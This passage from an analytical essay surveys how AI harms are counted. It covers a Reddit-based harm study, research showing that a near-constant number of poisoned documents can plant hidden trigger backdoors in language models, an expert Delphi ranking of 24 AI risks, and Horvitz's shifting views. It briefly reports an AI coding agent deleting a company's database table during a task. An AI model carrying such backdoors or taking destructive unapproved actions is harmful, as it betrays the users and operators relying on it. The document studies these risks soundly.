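Bad handovers between people and machines may be even harder to count. Investigators attributed the China Airlines accident mainly to the captain, so a database that allowed only one cause per case might list it as human error and omit the autopilot's role. Nobody died, though 274 people came close, so a count of deaths would leave the accident out.

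Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, looked for harms that don't reach these databases. They used a language model to filter 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026, and it classified 575,000 as being about harms from AI. Two researchers then checked 50 posts that the filter had kept and 50 that it had rejected. About 70% of the kept posts they checked were about AI harms, which suggests that the filter found about 400,000 such posts. The published accuracy figures imply that only one of the 50 rejected posts was about AI harms. But the filter rejected roughly five million posts, so the same error rate would mean it missed about 100,000.

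Even an accurate count of posts wouldn't be a count of incidents, because Rowe and colleagues included posts from people who were anxious about what AI might do as well as from people it had already harmed. They also chose the 1,000 forums with the highest proportions of such posts. They acknowledge that Reddit's users are younger, better educated and more often male and American than the public. They present the posts as early warnings, not as a measure of how common each harm is.

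The posts were useful as warnings because they revealed problems that a list written in advance could miss. Over the 18 months, more people complained about privacy and security breaches by AI agents, employers who adopted AI before it was ready, and their grief when a company discontinued an AI companion. The breaches would fit under bugs or cyberattacks in the October paper, but nothing on its list covers the grief.

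### How few poisoned documents an attacker needs

Experiments can reveal a weakness before it shows up in any incident database. In 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz named the training data as one way to attack an AI system, and later language models learn from text written by enormous numbers of strangers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this text an attacker would have to supply in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

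Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controlled a certain percentage of the training data, which was reassuring because even a small percentage is harder to supply as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers studied backdoors, which are hidden responses triggered only by a particular input, such as an odd phrase. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with the size of the training set. If an attacker had needed a fixed percentage of the data, the largest set would have required about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. The number also hardly changed with the amount of fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that developers use to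 adapt an existing model.

A plausible explanation is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the trigger. The attack gets easier in relative terms as models grow, because a larger training set includes more documents from strangers and the attacker needs to plant no more of them than before. Routine testing is unlikely to find the backdoor, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to type it.

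The 2015 warning about training data has therefore held up well, and the problem may be worse than it looked. The experiment shows that the attack works, but the leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. The experiment also didn't measure how often anyone tries the attack, so poisoned training data might still rank low by frequency.

### How 272 experts compared 24 risks

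Where researchers can't count incidents, they can at least ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The experts can then correct a misunderstanding or accept a good argument without knowing whether it came from someone famous.

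The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. It had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine worked at a frontier AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the analysis or the results.

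They took their 24 risks from an existing repository, whose compilers had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
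| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| System failures and limitations | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

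Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

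The levels covered ten kinds of harm. These are three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
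| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

A risk's severity score is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page from the research group behind the study, gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding up the results gives a score of

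0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55

This is a different measure from expected loss. Each step up the scale multiplies the money lost by about a hundred or more, but adds only one point to the score. The scheduling mistakes from the earlier example are certain to cost $1 billion, which is "severe", so they score 4. The blackout has a 99% chance of doing no harm and a 1% chance of being catastrophic, so it scores

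0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04

The mistakes score far higher, although the blackout's expected loss is five times as large. This kind of severity score therefore tends to rank nearly certain harms above rare disasters.

### The top five

Even so, the experts' five most severe risks were mostly society-wide dangers. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" are races in which companies or countries cut corners.

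| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

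The order within the top five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the scores of all 24 risks by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. By the experts' scores, taking precautions therefore matters much more than the differences among these five risks.

The order also changes with the measure, as it did for the hospitals and the blackout. Misalignment isn't among the top five risks by severity score, but the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, compared with 12.8% for false information.

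Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: the three at 11% or 12% in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The figure for environmental harm comes from the smallest group of experts, 34 people.

Comparing the two scenarios is the closest the study comes to measuring where extra work would do the most good. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell the most, by more than half, compared with 47% for misalignment, 43% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 39% for power centralization. If these figures were reliable, they would be a good argument for more work on slowing races between developers, a problem missing from the October paper.

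They aren't very reliable for this purpose, though. Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, so each expert may have imagined different policies. They also didn't ask which measures would work or what those measures would cost. A large fall might mean that a risk is easy to reduce, that people are already reducing it, or that it started higher. Percentage falls allow only for the last of these.

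In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's core researchers, calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". That makes competition awkward to rank beside the other risks. If competition leads a company to release an unsafe system that criminals then use to make a weapon, the disaster could belong under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

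### The five 2015 classes in the study

None of the 24 risks matches an October class exactly, but each class has a near relation.

| October class | Closest of the 24 risks | Experts in that field | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs | Lack of capability or robustness | 127 | 5–10% |
| Cyberattacks | Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 103 | 5–10% |
| Sorcerer's Apprentice | Misalignment | 125 | 9% |
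| Shared autonomy | Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | 5–10% |
| Socioeconomic effects | Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 11% |

Only the class that Dietterich and Horvitz thought computer scientists couldn't deal with alone stays above 10%. Its two-point difference from misalignment is too small to support a firm ranking, especially since the experts on each risk were largely different people. But nothing here suggests that bugs do the most harm, so any case for putting them first has to be that they are common or that researchers know what to do about them.

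The experts' comments on their ratings show how unclear the boundaries are. One expert described a story from social media about an AI coding agent that deleted a table from a company's working database while trying to complete a task. The expert counted this as an AI pursuing a goal that conflicted with a human one, though it could also be seen as a bug. The expert put the damage at perhaps a few thousand dollars for a small company, but said the same mistake in a national database of airline passengers would cause mayhem. The October paper makes nearly the same point, that access can make an unintelligent system dangerous.

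Another expert blamed AI for Boeing plane crashes, presumably the two 737 Max accidents. The flight-control software in those crashes followed fixed rules that engineers had written, and many people wouldn't call it AI. Anyone counting deaths from AI bugs has to decide whether to include cases like this, and a few such decisions could change the total by hundreds.

A third expert asked what a harm should be compared with. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and some versions overestimate it in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. More of these patients may die than if doctors used an expensive blood test instead, but the comparison changes if their insurance wouldn't have paid for the test. An incident database can record that a patient died waiting for a kidney, but not what would have happened without the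 formula.

For cyberattacks, the study separates attacks on AI systems, which the October paper covers, from attacks by people who use AI, which it omits. Experts rated the second kind as a much greater risk. They gave the category of weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and more of them chose it as a top concern than any other risk. The category also includes biological and nuclear weapons, so the 21% isn't a figure for cyberattacks alone. Slattery told Burnham that people who couldn't hack before may now be able to, and that those who could may do it faster or better. He added that most modern infrastructure depends on software, and that coding and hacking are among the fastest-growing AI abilities.

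### Why overreliance ranked both 8th and 20th

Besides rating risks in their own fields, all 272 experts picked the risks that concerned them most, up to three out of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%.

Overreliance and unsafe use came 8th by this measure but 20th by severity score. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

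The second reason is fairly convincing. The scale's ten kinds of harm don't include loss of skill, loneliness or emotional dependence. An expert who thinks people will slowly forget how to make decisions without AI has no obvious place to record this, unless it leads to deaths, financial losses or another listed harm. One participant chose overreliance as a top concern because they expected a gradual erosion of judgement that would be very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI.

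The category is also a loose match for shared autonomy, because it covers attachment to chatbots as well as misplaced trust in an emergency. Experts did consider health care highly vulnerable to it, which is closer to what Dietterich and Horvitz had in mind. But nobody asked the experts about a person who has to take over from a machine in a few seconds, so neither 8th nor 20th place can be treated as the rank of the October paper's fourth class.

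The scale would also understate how dangerous the handover on flight 006 was. The accident counts as "minor" for physical harm because nobody died. Pilots and engineers learn a lot from near misses, but these score very low on a scale that measures completed harm.

### How low the bar for catastrophe is

In the study, a loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe, which is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 therefore includes events much less severe than the near end of civilisation that readers will probably imagine.

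The economic wording is also ambiguous. MIT FutureTech describes catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse", but its $100 billion figure is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. A million people each losing $20,000 a year in wages for five years would reach that total, which would be terrible for them but hardly an economic collapse. Experts who went by the number would have given inequality and unemployment a much higher chance of catastrophe than those who went by the words.

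Harms at the same level can also be very unequal. Knight Capital's loss of $440 million counts as "severe", and so would the deaths of half a million people. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level that applied, so a financial loss alone could make the rating catastrophic.

The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after people testing the survey objected. Saeri and colleagues, citing an estimate of the cost of cybercrime, say some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage each year. At that rate, five years of losses would exceed $50 billion, half the new threshold.

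MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is plainly true of a million deaths, but less obvious for a $100 billion loss spread across the world, which some societies already accept from storms and road accidents. The paper's recommendation for stronger safeguards may well be right, but the 10% figure can't support it unless we know which kind of catastrophe the experts meant.

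The probabilities may also be too high for reasons unrelated to the bar. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that experts may worry most about the risks they have chosen to study. Specialists also tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than superforecasters do. In forecasting tournaments that counted only disasters with at least 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the gap comes from this tougher definition, so the lower figures don't refute the experts' estimates.

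Suspiciously, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every one of the 24 risks, including toxic content, even with mitigations. A few very worried people can raise an average a long way. If 90 of 100 experts said 1% and the other ten said 45%, the average would be 5.4%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts did disagree sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

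Nor should anyone combine the 24 figures into a single forecast. Eighteen independent risks with a 10% chance each would give

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

as the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The risks aren't independent, and several of them could describe the same event. Saeri and colleagues specifically warn against reading their results this way, and Slattery told Burnham that the aim was to show what deserves attention, not to predict that it will happen.

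Some of the estimates may be out of date in the other direction, because the experts gave their last answers in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some of them might now rate misalignment or AI security as more serious.

### Horvitz after 2015

By July 2017, Horvitz's own list of near-term concerns had grown to include biased predictions in health care and criminal justice, new forms of surveillance, targeted manipulation, criminal uses of AI and its destabilising effects in the military, alongside jobs and inequality. Several of these had been in his 2014 memo but not in the October paper. He also wanted social scientists, psychologists, economists and lawyers to help study AI's effects on society in general, whereas the October paper had sought help from outside computer science mainly on the economic effects.

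He still linked the fear of superintelligence to themes from age-old stories, but he didn't call the danger improbable. He wanted people who disagreed about it to talk to one another and specify how events might lead to a bad outcome. He also wanted help from engineers who understood software verification, security and failsafe design. He and Dietterich had made similar requests in 2015, but they had also reassured readers that the risk was small.

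In May 2023 Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, went further. He signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, which called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". His name is on the list published with the center's *Statement on AI Risk*. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories also included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

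Other signatories were also familiar from the 2015 debate. They included Stuart Russell, as well as Bill Gates, who had publicly disagreed with Horvitz about superintelligence. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose book the October paper had cited on automation and wages, signed too, so evidently a person can be concerned about both jobs and extinction.

Horvitz's signature is a marked change of emphasis from January 2015, when he said he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of machine intelligence. The signature is also hard to reconcile with "far in the future", because few people would call a danger a global priority if they thought it could safely wait for decades.

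The statement is easier to reconcile with "very small" because it gives no probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could still sign it, because the loss would be so vast. It also doesn't mention loss of control, so a person who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign for that reason alone.

The statement also puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and doesn't compare it with bugs or bad handovers of control. Horvitz could without contradiction have signed it and still thought that most computer scientists should work on ordinary failures, as long as some worked on the worst ones. Horvitz signed only for himself, so his signature is not evidence of what Dietterich had come to believe.
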